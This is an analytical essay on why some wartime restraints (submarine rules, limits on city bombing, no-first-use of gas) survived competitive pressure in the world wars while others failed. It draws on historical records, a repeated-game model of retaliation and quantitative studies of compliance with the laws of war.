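# How wartime restraints fare under competitive pressure

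## The three restraints and the question they raise

A restraint in war is a limit on weapons, targets or places that a state observes even though breaking it could bring an advantage. Rivalry puts such limits under pressure because a side that holds back may lose ground if its enemy does not, and each side knows the other faces the same risk. Some restraints have collapsed under that pressure within weeks of a war's start, while others have lasted through years of fighting between bitter enemies.

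The Second World War offers examples of both. Before the war, governments and the public singled out three ways of fighting as inhumane and illegitimate: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians from the air, and poison gas. The stigma only loosely matched the cruelty of the weapon. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, which compares the three, the American political scientist Legro (1994) points out that the Allies came to accept burning Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some people still thought gas illegitimate for the same task.

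Military planners thought all three means were useful. This matters because giving up a useless weapon takes no restraint. Submarines could cut off an enemy's trade, and the rules for sparing crews made them less effective. Hugh Trenchard, who led the British air staff after the First World War, said bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its material effect. As for gas, British reviewers in July 1939 expected chemical troops to play a larger part in a future war than they had in the last one. After tests that December, British officers wrote that they had "a potential weapon of great value".

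Both governments nevertheless entered the war wanting to keep the limits. Hitler hoped to avoid a war with Britain and the United States, and remembered that unrestricted submarine attacks had helped bring the Americans into the First World War against Germany. His U-boats therefore sailed with strict orders to respect the rules. In 1938 a British government committee had even considered giving up the naval blockade, the country's most effective weapon at sea, in exchange for restrictions on air warfare.

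### What the two sides promised

On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the British and French governments published a joint declaration in answer to an appeal from President Roosevelt. Lord Mottistone read it in the House of Lords ten days later, and the text is in Hansard (1939), the official record of Parliament. It covers all three means of warfare. The two governments had ordered their commanders to bombard only "strictly military objectives in the narrowest sense of the word". Their submarines would follow the rules of 1936, and they would observe the Geneva Protocol of 1925, the treaty against gas and bacteriological weapons. They reserved the right to take whatever action they thought appropriate if the enemy broke any of these restrictions.

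The German replies came with conditions too. Lord Halifax, the Foreign Secretary, read them to the Lords on 14 September, in an exchange recorded in Hansard as *War and Civilians: German Declarations*. Germany promised to observe the Geneva Protocol throughout the war but reserved "full liberty of action" if the enemy infringed it. Hitler told Roosevelt that the German air force had orders to attack only military objectives, and that these orders could stand only if opposing air forces followed the same rule.

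This conditional structure is reciprocity, in which each side keeps a limit as long as the other does and answers a breach with a breach. The text of the Geneva Protocol prohibits the use of gas altogether, but the German and Anglo-French reservations reduced the prohibition to a no-first-use pledge, a promise not to use a weapon unless the enemy uses it first.

The reservations differed in scope. Germany's reservation on gas covered only breaches of the gas treaty. Under the Anglo-French clause, a breach of any restriction left Britain and France free to take any action they considered appropriate. Read literally, the clause could have released them from their promise about gas after the sinking of a passenger liner, but they never used it that way. The submarine rules failed in the autumn of 1939, the limit on bombing held until the following spring, and the limit on gas outlasted both.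 Each restraint seems to have held or failed for its own reasons, even though the clause linked them.

Reciprocity also requires some agreement about whose conduct counts. On the morning of 13 September there were reports that the German High Command intended to bomb and shell open towns in Poland. The next day Lord Strabolgi, speaking for Labour, asked whether the German promises applied on every front or only between Germany and Britain. Halifax answered that he saw no geographical restriction in the wording, though he said he was reading it only as a layman. If he was right, Germany may have broken the condition within a fortnight. The clause permitted Britain to respond but let it decide whether and when, and Britain kept to its own limit on bombing Germany for another eight months.

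It was also hard to establish what the enemy had done. According to Hansard (1939), the government told the Commons on 4 October that Germany had given its assurance about gas on the understanding that Britain would also observe the Protocol. The member who had raised the matter immediately asked whether Germany had dropped gas bombs in Poland, and the minister said he would prefer advance notice of that question.

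Strabolgi had warned the Lords on 13 September, in the second week of the war, that the public would soon demand reprisals. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act of war that a state commits in answer to an enemy's unlawful act. Reprisal is narrower than reciprocity, which can also govern limits that no law imposes. Strabolgi considered reprisals at sea unthinkable, whatever the U-boats did. If Germany waged illegal air warfare, he wanted freedom to bomb economic and military targets even if a great many civilians died, though he ruled out deliberate attacks on civilians. So even a single speaker did not apply the same rule to all three restraints.

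In the same debate, Mottistone worried that once a limit on bombing began to give way, there would be no firebreak, meaning a line between restraint and escalation that both sides can recognise. He imagined an air force bombing a small town because it contains a small factory, then a larger town, then a city, until each side destroys the other's capital. Halifax partly agreed. He said that modern war drew the whole of a nation's industry into the fighting, which made combatants and non-combatants far harder to tell apart, but he still thought governments could draw some broad distinctions.

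### How the three limits fared

The table sets out what happened between Britain and Germany. Its dates follow Legro's account.

| Rule | Legal status in September 1939 | How long it lasted | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines may not sink merchant or passenger ships without providing for the safety of those aboard | Treaty law since 1930; the major powers, including Britain and Germany, reaffirmed it in 1936 | Weeks. Germany was largely ignoring it against Britain by October 1939; Britain followed in spring 1940 | Unrestricted submarine warfare: sinking merchant ships without warning and without providing for those aboard |
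| Air forces may not bomb civilians or undefended cities | No treaty; public declarations on each side, conditional on the enemy's conduct | Nine months to a year | Large-scale bombing of cities |
| Neither side may use poison gas first | Geneva Protocol of 1925, plus an exchange of pledges in September 1939 | The whole war | Nothing; both sides kept stocks of gas |

The range in the second row comes from two ways of dating the end of the agreement on bombing. In his article, Legro says the agreement kept its legitimacy for the first nine months. That takes it to May 1940, when British bombers struck Mönchengladbach on the night of the 11th and the government approved a strategic offensive on the 15th. In the opening of *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), a longer study of the same three restraints, he gives the figure as a year. A year fits the late summer of 1940, when a German raid hit London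 by accident, Britain bombed Berlin in response, and the limit on attacking capital cities also ended. The starting point is disputed too. Historians still disagree about whether Warsaw and Rotterdam were defended cities when the Luftwaffe bombed them, in which case the raids may have been permissible, or whether these were simply terror raids.

The third row applies to Britain and Germany, but not to the war as a whole. According to Legro, Polish troops used mustard gas while defending a bridge at Jasło in 1939 and killed several German soldiers. British reports of 1942 left little doubt that Japan was using gas in China.

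### Why compare them, and how far

When a limit holds in one war and fails in another, it is hard to tell why, because the wars differ in so many ways. The second may have had higher stakes or more ruthless leaders. Britain and Germany in the Second World War come closer to a controlled comparison, because the same two enemies fought the same war under all three restraints. As Legro argues, differences in the stakes cannot explain why the outcomes differed. A general difference in goodwill cannot explain it either, since all three cases involved the same two countries.

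The limit on gas survived even the collapse of the Third Reich in 1945, when the Allies feared a desperate last use and the German leadership had little left to lose. This contradicts the familiar claim that total war sweeps all limits away. Nor did restraints backed by firm law consistently outlast looser understandings, as is often assumed. The submarine rules were treaty law that both governments had reaffirmed three years before the war, yet they failed first. The limit on bombing lasted longer without a treaty, while the limit on gas had a treaty and held. Legal form may well have mattered in other ways, but it does not explain why some of these three restraints outlasted others.

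Expectations do not explain which of the three restraints held, either. Governments expected gas to be used in the next war and spent heavily on preparing for it, yet the restraint on gas was the one that held.

The first limit of the comparison is its small number of cases. Legro's summary table has seven rows, but only because it counts Britain and Germany separately and includes two British submarine incidents. The rows cover three means of warfare and one pair of states. The three means differ in many ways, including whether the fighting took place on land, at sea or in the air, how dangerous it was for the attacker to obey the rule, how easily a breach could be told from an accident, and the attitude of the armed service that would have to do the job. Three outcomes are too few to separate so many possible causes. A writer with a favoured explanation can usually find some feature that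 gas had and the other two lacked. Legro's explanation is the armed services' beliefs about how to fight, and his cases are better suited to showing that it deserves attention than that it is better than every rival.

The cases are also not independent, because the same cabinets and staffs handled all three and could apply lessons from one to another.

A restraint is really tested only while breaking it would bring an advantage, and in the first months of the war that advantage would often have been small. Churchill opposed unrestricted bombing on 7 May 1940 because he believed that Germany had the stronger air force. Germany began the war with some 26 ocean-going submarines and could keep about a third of them on station at a time. According to Legro, it expected no significant strategic advantage from dropping the submarine rules at once. Some of what looks like restraint in 1939 and early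 1940 may therefore have been prudence. It also means that the submarine rules gave way when Germany had fairly little to gain from breaking them, which does not fit well with any theory that limits simply fail once the temptation grows large enough.

For these reasons, the three restraints are more useful for ruling out explanations than for proving one. Any explanation of why restraints last has to fit all three, and then be tested against other wars and other kinds of limits.

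### Approval rules

The three restraints all concern what a state's forces may attack or which weapons they may use. States also make internal approval rules, which determine who must consent before the state uses force.

In May 1940, for example, the Royal Air Force wanted to bomb targets in Germany, but the decision lay with the British Cabinet, which debated it day after day during the German offensive in the west. Bomber Command was supposed to wait for the answer, but its aircraft hit Mönchengladbach four days before the official go-ahead. The historian H. W. Koch has speculated that the command acted on its own authority, but Legro, who reports this, finds the evidence inconclusive. He notes that ministers showed little irritation on 15 May when they heard of another raid the night before, which suggests that by then they had approved some limited operation.

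A restraint can exist without an approval rule of this sort. A paper from the British Embassy in Washington (1939), dated 12 September, discussed difficult targets, such as a convoy of lorries passing through a town or a troopship beside a commercial wharf. These were unquestionably military objectives, but bombing them might endanger civilians out of all proportion to the gain. Commanders were to decide "in the spirit of these instructions", so they were bound by the limit but didn't need approval from above for each attack. An approval rule can also exist without restraint, because a cabinet that insists on approving every raid may approve all of them.

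The two kinds of rule also differ in what an enemy can observe. In May 1940 the Germans could see where British bombs had fallen but not whether the Cabinet had consented. Hitler is said to have guessed that someone had panicked under the strain of the battle in France, or that the air force had acted alone, and he ordered no retaliation. The German army had similarly assumed, after the Poles used gas at Jasło, that the Polish high command had not ordered it. Legro thinks this assumption was correct but based more on hope than on analysis. An enemy can thus have good reason to care who approved an attack, because that helps show whether the breach was deliberate, but have no reliable way to find out.

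Suppose the Cabinet had quietly handed the whole decision to Bomber Command in the autumn of 1939, and Bomber Command had kept dropping leaflets, as it was then doing. The approval rule would have been gone, but Germany would have noticed nothing and had nothing to respond to. There is still pressure to drop such a rule, because getting consent takes time and a rival that doesn't require it may act sooner.

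That leaves two questions. When a rival could gain by breaking restraints, what distinguishes those that survive from those that don't? And do approval rules, which an enemy can hardly observe and has no obvious way to punish, share the features of those that survive?

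## How the threat of retaliation holds a limit in place

The declarations of September 1939 relied on the threat of retaliation. Whether such a threat restrains a side depends on how much that side could gain by breaking the limit, how likely the enemy is to retaliate, and how much that side would lose if the enemy did. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, combines these three quantities in a single inequality.

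### Restraint as a repeated game

Suppose two enemies each choose, every month of a war, whether to keep a limit or violate it. If both keep it, each gets a payoff R for that month, and if both violate it, each gets P. If only one violates it, that side gets T, for temptation, and the other gets the lowest payoff of all. If T is larger than R and R is larger than P, each side would most like to violate alone, but both prefer joint restraint to joint violation. In this game, known as the prisoner's dilemma, each side would violate if they had to choose only once, because violating gives it a higher payoff whatever the other does.

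Facing the same choice every month changes each side's calculation, because the enemy can retaliate the next month. Suppose each side keeps the limit until it notices a violation, then violates permanently. Let q be the chance that, in a month when one side violates, the other notices and responds this way. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a side gives to the next month relative to the present one. δ is low when a government is impatient or thinks the war may end soon.

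A side that always keeps the limit collects R every month, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A side that violates once collects T now. From the next month on it gets P for good with probability q, and R for good with probability 1 − q. Restraint pays at least as well as violation if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δ[qP + (1 − q)R]/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R).

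The left side is the violator's expected future loss, and the right side is the immediate gain, scaled so that the two are comparable. The inequality is the same if the violator plans to keep violating the limit every month until the enemy catches it.

Invented payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1 illustrate the condition. R − P and T − R are both 2, so it simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). If every violation draws retaliation (q = 1), restraint requires a δ of at least 0.5. If only one in four does (q = 0.25), it requires at least 0.8. If q = 0, the left side of the inequality is zero, and restraint cannot be sustained at any δ below 1. Approval rules inside one state come close to this case. A bigger temptation also raises the required δ. With T = 9 and the other payoffs unchanged, δ must be at least 0.75 when every violation draws retaliation and about 0.92 when one in four does.

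The value of q depends on the enemy both noticing a violation and retaliating, so an enemy that sees every violation but cannot retaliate deters no more than one that sees none.

When the inequality holds, restraint is possible but not guaranteed. If each side expects the other to always violate the limit, neither gains by holding back alone, so mutual violation is also stable. Whether the two sides end up in restraint or violation depends on what each expects of the other.

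### What the model leaves out

This model assumes that neither side ever sees a violation that did not happen. In a real war, bombers miss their targets and false reports reach headquarters. Let e be the chance each month that such a mistake sets off permanent violation even though both sides have kept the limit. If e is 0.05, mutual restraint lasts twenty months on average and then ends by accident. Mistakes also weaken the motive for restraint while it lasts, because a side that keeps the limit may suffer retaliation anyway. With the illustrative payoffs, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2e), so at q = 0.25 the required δ rises from 0.8 to about 0.87. A side can lower the risk by letting doubtful incidents pass, as the German army did after the Polish use of gas at Jasło. But an enemy who notices this may conclude that it can disguise a deliberate violation as an accident, which lowers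 q.

The model also assumes that the victim of a violation can still retaliate the next month. A decisive first blow can remove that ability. James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, gives examples in a draft of his book on the laws of war, presented at the *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a seminar series of New York University's Institute for International Law and Justice. Germany destroyed much of the Soviet air force in the first days of its 1941 invasion, and for years afterwards the Soviet Union could not respond in kind to raids on its cities. In 1982 Israel shot down 29 Syrian aircraft over Lebanon without loss, and Syria stopped flying there. Some victims never had the means to retaliate. Ethiopia had too few aircraft to respond when Italy bombed its civilians, and China had no gas to use against Japan.

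If both sides know which month of a war will be the last, neither has a reason to hold back in that month, because the other cannot retaliate afterward. Since both will break the limit in the last month anyway, neither has anything to lose by breaking it in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month back to the start. Real wars rarely end on a known date, but as the end comes into view, the weight a side gives to the future (δ) falls, most of all for a government that does not expect to survive defeat. This suggests that losers break limits late in a war.

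Morrow (2009) makes the opposite prediction in *Modeling Minutia*, the mathematical companion to the draft. He treats a war as a series of battles, each moving the front one step towards total victory for one side or the other. Before every battle, each government decides what share of its soldiers it will order to violate the rules. Violations improve its chance of winning the battle but increase the harm the war does to both sides. The closer a side is to victory, the more it gains by winning the next battle, which makes violations more attractive. Morrow therefore predicts that late in a war the likely violator is the winning side, because it wants to finish the war.

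The historical record supports neither prediction. The IILJ draft lists nine cases in which one side, after at least a year of war, was the first to violate a limit and went on to violate it seriously. The violator was not clearly winning in any of these cases, and it was clearly losing in only one. That was Serbia in 1915, whose retreating army forced about 40,000 Austro-Hungarian prisoners to march with it across the Albanian mountains. In five cases the fighting was roughly even. Nine cases are very few, and some of the dates mark only the first atrocity for which Morrow could find good evidence.

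*Modeling Minutia* also shows that the prisoner's dilemma is only one possible situation. It arises when each side would gain by violating the limit, but both prefer joint restraint to joint violation. In other cases, only one side would gain by violating. Sometimes neither side would gain even if the other did not retaliate, so the limit holds without any threat. Fear of retaliation is therefore not necessarily the reason a limit has held.

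### Why limits settle on conspicuous lines

The inequality does not determine which limit two enemies will keep. They could agree on many different ones, but they are at war and can hardly negotiate. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies who have to guess at each other's intentions settle on lines that stand out to both of them, and gas was his example. "No gas" leaves nothing to guess, whereas with "some gas" each side would have to guess how much the other would allow, where and against whom. A more elaborate rule might have served both sides better, but they could not have arrived at it without talking.

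A conspicuous line is also easier to enforce. If the limit is "no gas", any gas is a violation, so violations are easier to recognise (q rises) and harder to confuse with permitted conduct (e falls). If the limit is "some gas", a side can use slightly more each month without giving its enemy an obvious moment to respond.

The argument is too easy to apply in hindsight, because a line that held tends to look conspicuous afterwards. A clear line also makes violations easier to see without reducing the temptation to commit them. The submarine rules were not especially vague, yet they failed first.

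### How closely enemies match each other's conduct

*Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) describes a dataset that can be used to test some of these ideas. It covers wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion, which began in 1899, to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case is one state's conduct towards one enemy on one issue, so French treatment of German prisoners in the First World War and German treatment of French prisoners are separate cases. The nine issues are aerial bombing, armistices, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners of war, declarations of war, and the wounded. Morrow and Jo left out pairs of enemies that never fought each other, such as the United States and Bulgaria in the First World War, and merged states that fought under a single command.

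Each case has scores for how serious and how frequent the violations were, what part the authorities played, how clearly the acts broke the law, and how good the evidence was. Morrow's measure of compliance multiplies seriousness by frequency and groups the results into four levels. According to the IILJ draft, 41 per cent of 947 cases show full compliance, 32 per cent high compliance, 21 per cent low compliance and 6 per cent noncompliance. Morrow left declarations of war out of this count because a state declares war only once and its enemy cannot answer in kind.

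The two sides of a war tend to behave alike. They show the same level of compliance in 290 of 533 pairings of enemies on a given issue, or 54 per cent, and differ by more than one level in only 38. If their conduct were unrelated, about a third of pairings would match. Replies also come quickly. The draft estimates that after one side first violates a rule, the chance that the other does so is almost five in six within five days and 95 per cent within a month.

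Retaliation would produce figures like these, but the figures don't prove that it occurred. Enemies may behave alike because they are fighting the same war under the same conditions, and Morrow did find worse conduct in bloodier wars. He tries to separate the effect of the enemy's conduct from the causes of that conduct, but each score covers a whole war, so the scores can't show whether one act provoked another. He also acknowledges that where both sides complied, the data can't be used to distinguish fear of a reply from self-restraint. The replies may also have come quickly for another reason. Many first violations happen when a certain kind of fighting begins or when an army takes its first prisoners, and both sides tend to reach that point at about the same time.

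Violations also tend to come early. The daily risk of a first violation falls by more than half in the first month of a war and to about an eighth of its original level after a year. That fits the simple model, in which a side that stands to gain more from breaking a limit than it would lose to retaliation has no reason to wait.

Morrow and Jo report that states retaliate more strongly against violations soldiers commit without orders than against deliberate state policy. This is surprising, since states might be expected to overlook unordered violations, as the Germans did after Jasło. Morrow suggests that retaliation may not move a government that has already decided to break a rule, but may push one whose soldiers are disobeying it to discipline them. In the later IILJ draft, though, the difference in retaliation is no longer statistically significant.

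The biggest differences in the data are between issues. The figures in the table come from the IILJ draft, with percentages calculated from its counts. The combined score is the sum of the two sides' compliance levels, from 2 (full compliance by both) to 8 (noncompliance by both).

| Issue | Pairings of enemies | Either side violated | Average combined score | Average score where both sides violated |
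|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 23% | 2.49 | 5.89 |
| Armistices | 34 | 62% | 3.29 | 4.53 |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 76% | 3.56 | 5.13 |
| Aerial bombing | 80 | 75% | 3.39 | 4.70 |
| Cultural property | 33 | 97% | 4.18 | 4.38 |
| Wounded | 59 | 97% | 4.24 | 4.74 |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 93% | 4.64 | 5.34 |
| Civilians | 90 | 98% | 5.09 | 5.39 |

The rows follow Morrow's ranking, which allows for other differences between the cases. He explains the order by how easily individuals can violate each rule on their own initiative. A soldier can't use gas unless his commanders issue it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian or a man trying to surrender. Ship captains and pilots fall in between. When many people can violate a rule, mistaken attribution is again a problem, because the enemy finds it harder to tell policy from indiscipline, and feuds on the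 battlefield can destroy a limit that both governments wanted to keep. Morrow also mentions a simpler reason, which is that civilians usually have no way of hitting back.

The way Morrow and Jo coded gas makes compliance look better than it was. If the specialist literature reported no use of gas by a state, they counted that state as fully compliant, on the assumption that any state could have acquired the weapon. For bombing, they left out states with no air force. A country that never had gas and never considered using it therefore counts as compliant, although it gave nothing up. The last column of the table is evidence against the idea that gas is naturally easy to restrain. In the nine pairings where both sides used chemical or biological weapons, their conduct was worse than on any other issue. One of the nine is Britain and Germany in the First World War, which the draft singles out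 as far worse than its statistical model predicted. Nine is a small number, but Schelling's argument would predict this pattern, since there is no obvious place to stop between no gas and a great deal of it.

In a different test, Morrow checked whether enemies retaliate on one issue for a violation on another, for example by bombing cities because their prisoners were mistreated. He found a statistically significant link in five of 28 combinations of issues, at a threshold where chance alone would produce about three. In two of those five, worse conduct by one side went with better conduct by the other, the opposite of retaliation. He calls the evidence weak, but it suggests that states mostly answer a violation with one of the same type. Consistent with this, Britain didn't respond to the sinkings at sea in 1939 by bombing cities or releasing gas.

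A side can retaliate in kind only if it has the means. The draft lists sixteen cases in which one side complied while its enemy committed serious violations. In most of them the compliant side had no real way to retaliate, as with North Korea and North Vietnam under American bombing. The others mainly concern wounded soldiers, whom some armies kept treating humanely whatever the enemy did. Some armies do show restraint without expecting any in return, but this seems to be rare.

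### Whether treaties strengthen the threat

Morrow's main claim about law is that a treaty works through retaliation. By ratifying it, two states tell each other publicly which acts they will treat as violations, and each then expects the other to respond to them. In the IILJ draft, when both states have ratified the relevant treaty, the link between one side's conduct and the other's is 28 to 162 per cent stronger than in other cases, and full compliance is somewhat more common.

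The simple counts hardly show this. Compliance was full in 42 per cent of cases where both sides had ratified and 39 per cent where they had not. The average gap between the two sides' conduct is the same whether both had ratified or neither had. It is wider where only one had, and conduct in those wars was also worse. Morrow's result therefore depends on statistical adjustments for other differences between the cases, chiefly the issue at stake. Some adjustment is clearly necessary, since there was no treaty on bombing to ratify, but a finding that appears only after adjustment deserves less confidence than one visible in the unadjusted figures.

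Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) also found that democracies are more likely to comply with a treaty if they have ratified it, while ratification makes no difference to how non-democracies behave. The draft adds that democracies that have not ratified the relevant treaty have the worst record of all. Bombing explains part of this, because democracies carried out most of the century's big bombing campaigns. When Morrow leaves bombing out, the effect shrinks by about a third. He argues that a state acting on principle would also spare people whom no treaty protects, so he takes the result as evidence against moral restraint.

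Schelling's argument implies that a clear rule produces a stronger response to violations, but the draft is inconsistent on whether this happens. In one place it reports that legal clarity has little effect on how strongly states respond, and none when both states have ratified the relevant treaty. In the discussion of the same results, it says that states respond more strongly to clear violations and treats this as support for the importance of bright lines. The data include only ten cases of legally disputed violations between states that had both ratified, which is too few to settle the question.

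Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about treaties. They studied all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that states bound by the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians. Democracies that had signed did no better, and neither did states in wars where both sides were parties to the treaty. States killed many more civilians when they fought wars of attrition or fought guerrillas, when they sought to conquer territory or had other expansive aims, and when the war was long. On this view, states kill civilians when they think it will force an early surrender or cripple the enemy's war production.

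The two results conflict less than they seem to. Valentino and his colleagues counted only civilian deaths, and the treatment of civilians is the issue on which Morrow found the worst compliance. Individual soldiers can commit many of these violations, and the victims cannot retaliate, so a treaty that works by strengthening retaliation should have the least effect there. Since Morrow finds that joint ratification has no effect apart from retaliation, a study of average death tolls could easily miss the effect he describes. The results still conflict in one respect, because Morrow claims that democracies keep the treaties they ratify, and the figures for civilian deaths don't show the effect this should have.

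The choice of measure matters a good deal in this field. Valentino and colleagues report that their findings differ in part from those of Alexander Downes, another political scientist who studied the same subject in the same year. Downes recorded only whether a state had victimized civilians, not how many it had killed, and he left out states he judged incapable of victimizing them. Valentino and his colleagues included those states, and they say they cannot identify exactly why the findings differ.

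Morrow's data also have gaps, because many of the wars are obscure and soldiers who commit atrocities try to hide them. Where he and Jo found nothing about one side's conduct, they filled in a standard score, which for civilians, prisoners and the wounded assumed occasional serious violations. Some other scores rest on a single sentence in a history book. The main patterns held up with and without the standard scores, and when Morrow gave more weight to well-documented cases, but these checks can't make up for evidence that nobody recorded.

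The hardest problem is selection, because states choose which treaties to join. A government that already intends to behave decently may sign because it won't have to change its behaviour, and its good conduct then looks like an effect of the treaty. Wallace, in *Regulating Conflict*, studied how quickly states ratified the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their two protocols of 1977. He found that countries with recent experience of war were slower to ratify, whether they had won or lost, apparently because they wanted to keep their freedom of action for the next war. If these reluctant states are also more likely to commit violations, comparing members with non-members makes treaties look more effective than they are. Such a bias would weaken Morrow's finding about democracies, but it would make the null result of Valentino and his colleagues more striking, since they found no difference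 even with the bias in the treaties' favour.

German treatment of prisoners in the Second World War shows how hard it is to separate the causes. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of the finished book, quotes Morrow's figures that about 4 per cent of Western prisoners in German camps died, compared with 57 per cent of Soviet prisoners. This fits the theory, since Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaty on prisoners and the Soviet Union had not. But in the east Germany was also fighting a war of conquest and extermination, and Soviet ratification seems unlikely to have saved most of the Soviet prisoners who died.

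Chilton admires the book but finds it difficult to follow how Morrow tests each of his hypotheses. He also notes that the results begin with a comparison of democracies and other states, which does not come from the theory. His most interesting objection is that if ratification matters because it reveals what a state intends, it reveals less as the decades pass and nearly every state joins. By his count, 196 countries have accepted the Conventions of 1949, many of them generations ago, so an enemy can now learn very little from a state's ratification.

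### Conditional and unconditional rules

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 were an attempt to move away from conditional restraint. Their first article commits states to respect the rules "in all circumstances", and they forbid reprisals against the people they protect. Older law was more openly conditional. *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009), an article in a Harvard law journal, distinguishes two kinds of condition. A rule may bind a state only in wars against enemies who have also accepted it, or it may allow a state to suspend compliance once the enemy has violated it. Germany's 1939 pledge on gas carried the second kind of condition.

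Governments still think in terms of reciprocity. Bryan Peeler, a political scientist at the University of Manitoba, gives examples in the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025). The United States and Britain were reluctant to accept the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions partly because they doubted that irregular fighters would reciprocate. Ukraine presents its treatment of Russian prisoners as proof that it respects international norms, and says it expects the same treatment for its own. These statements show how governments justify their conduct, which may have had other causes.

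Peeler borrows a distinction from another political scientist, Robert Keohane. Specific reciprocity is a direct exchange, in which one side complies because the other does. Diffuse reciprocity is a looser expectation that good conduct will bring some return over time, perhaps from allies or neutral states rather than the enemy. The model above includes only specific reciprocity. If diffuse reciprocity matters in practice, a state may lose something by committing a violation even when its enemy cannot retaliate, provided that someone else can see the violation and is willing to punish it.

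## Submarine warfare, where obeying the rule endangered the submarine

The war at sea involved outsiders of this kind, since German submarines operated in waters crowded with neutral ships and passengers. In both world wars, fear of the United States held Germany back for a time. The limit at issue was the prize rules, which required a warship to stop and search a merchant ship, and get its crew to safety, before sinking it. These rules dated from the age of sail and were meant for warships with guns, spare men and room for prisoners. A submarine had little of these, so a captain who obeyed the rules put his own boat in danger.

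### An attack under prize rules

A submarine captain who meets a lone freighter in the open ocean and means to follow the rules must first get close. According to an article that the U.S. Naval Institute published in the early 1930s, a freighter whose crew saw a submarine on the horizon could usually escape. The submarine therefore has to approach underwater, from ahead, and surface close by. That leaves only a few minutes to give a summons the freighter's crew will recognise. On the surface, the submarine is no longer hidden, which is its main protection. Its hull is thin, and a single shell hole may leave it unable to dive.

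Once a submarine's captain signals a freighter to stop, the freighter's master knows where the submarine is. He can try to ram it, fire on it if he has a gun, or radio its position. If he stops, the submarine's crew must check the freighter's papers and cargo to find out whether they may lawfully destroy it, and the submarine has to wait on the surface while they do.

Making the freighter's crew safe is harder still, because a submarine has no room for them and a lifeboat far from land isn't safe. When U-17 stopped the British steamer Glitra in October 1914, the Germans let the crew take to the boats and towed them towards the shore. A submarine could hardly come closer to full compliance, but it couldn't dive with boats in tow. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing the submarine. *Targeting Enemy Merchant Shipping*, a study of the law, records that the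 British delegate Lord Lee argued that a submarine's construction made it useless for rescue.

The Naval Institute article concluded from this argument that a lone submarine in mid-ocean can never lawfully sink a ship that stops, because it can never make the crew safe. The submarine's captain therefore has no lawful reason to risk summoning a ship to stop, and a merchant captain who sees a submarine surface in front of him may as well assume that its captain means to break the law.

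The danger of obeying the rule depended largely on what the defender did. Until 1917, German submarines made most of their sinkings on the surface and roughly followed the rules, usually leaving the crew in their lifeboats. A submarine carried few torpedoes, and it could save them by using its deck gun to sink an unarmed ship with no help nearby.

### How the defender raised the cost

Britain armed its merchant ships, so a submarine that surfaced to order one to stop risked a gunfight at short range. It also sent out decoys called Q-ships, which looked like harmless steamers but had naval crews and hidden guns. They had their first successes in 1915. A decoy could destroy only a submarine that surfaced, so it was most dangerous to captains who followed the rules.

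Britain prepared similar measures before the next war. Admiralty instructions issued in 1938, which fell into German hands, told merchant captains to defend themselves against any U-boat that clearly intended to capture them. From the start of the war, merchant ships also had standing orders to report the position of every submarine they sighted. At the Nuremberg trial of Karl Dönitz, the commander of the German submarines, his lawyers argued that this made the ships part of British intelligence. This account comes from the Navy Department Library's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*, which condenses a report by three American naval officers who attended the trial.

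As more merchant ships joined convoys, sailing together under naval escort, the prize rules covered a shrinking number of ships that still sailed alone. Both sides at the trial agreed that a ship loses its right to a summons when it accepts an escort. A submarine that surfaced beside a convoy to give a summons would in any case have faced warships.

The treaties did not forbid merchant ships to carry guns or radios, and governments had good reason to provide them to protect their sailors. But these measures gave the attacker more reason to strike without warning, which in turn gave the defender more reason to arm its ships. Each government could therefore claim, with some justice, that the other had made the rule unworkable.

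### The American penalty, 1915 to 1917

In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around the British Isles a war zone, where its submarines would attack Allied merchant ships without warning. It presented this as retaliation for the British blockade, which was cutting off German imports. Neutral ships were officially exempt, though the German Admiralty thought a few "accidental" sinkings would help by frightening the rest away.

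On 7 May 1915 a submarine torpedoed the British liner Lusitania, killing many people, more than a hundred of them Americans. The American government protested, and Germany secretly ordered its captains to spare passenger ships. After a U-boat sank the liner Arabic that August, Germany publicly suspended the campaign. A U-boat attack on the steamer Sussex in March 1916 led to the Sussex pledge, in which Germany promised not to sink merchant ships until the people aboard had taken to the lifeboats. The pledge was looser than the full prize rules, but it meant giving up surprise attacks on them. Each time, Germany gave way to the neutral United States. Britain had no comparable influence over the campaign.

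The pledge lasted less than a year. On 22 December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff (1916), chief of the Admiralty Staff, sent the army command a memorandum arguing for unrestricted submarine warfare. He estimated that about 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain, including some 3 million tons of neutral ships. Without restrictions, he wrote, the U-boats would sink 600,000 tons a month and scare away at least two fifths of the neutral traffic. After five months Britain would have lost 39 per cent of its sea trade and would have to ask for peace. If the restrictions stayed, he expected the U-boats to sink 400,000 tons a month and Britain to lose about 18 per cent of its trade, which he thought it could bear.

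He expected unrestricted attacks to sink 3 million tons over five months instead of 2 million, and to keep away another 1.2 million tons of neutral shipping. More than half of the extra 2.2 million tons would therefore come from frightening neutrals, which Germany could not do without risking the American penalty.

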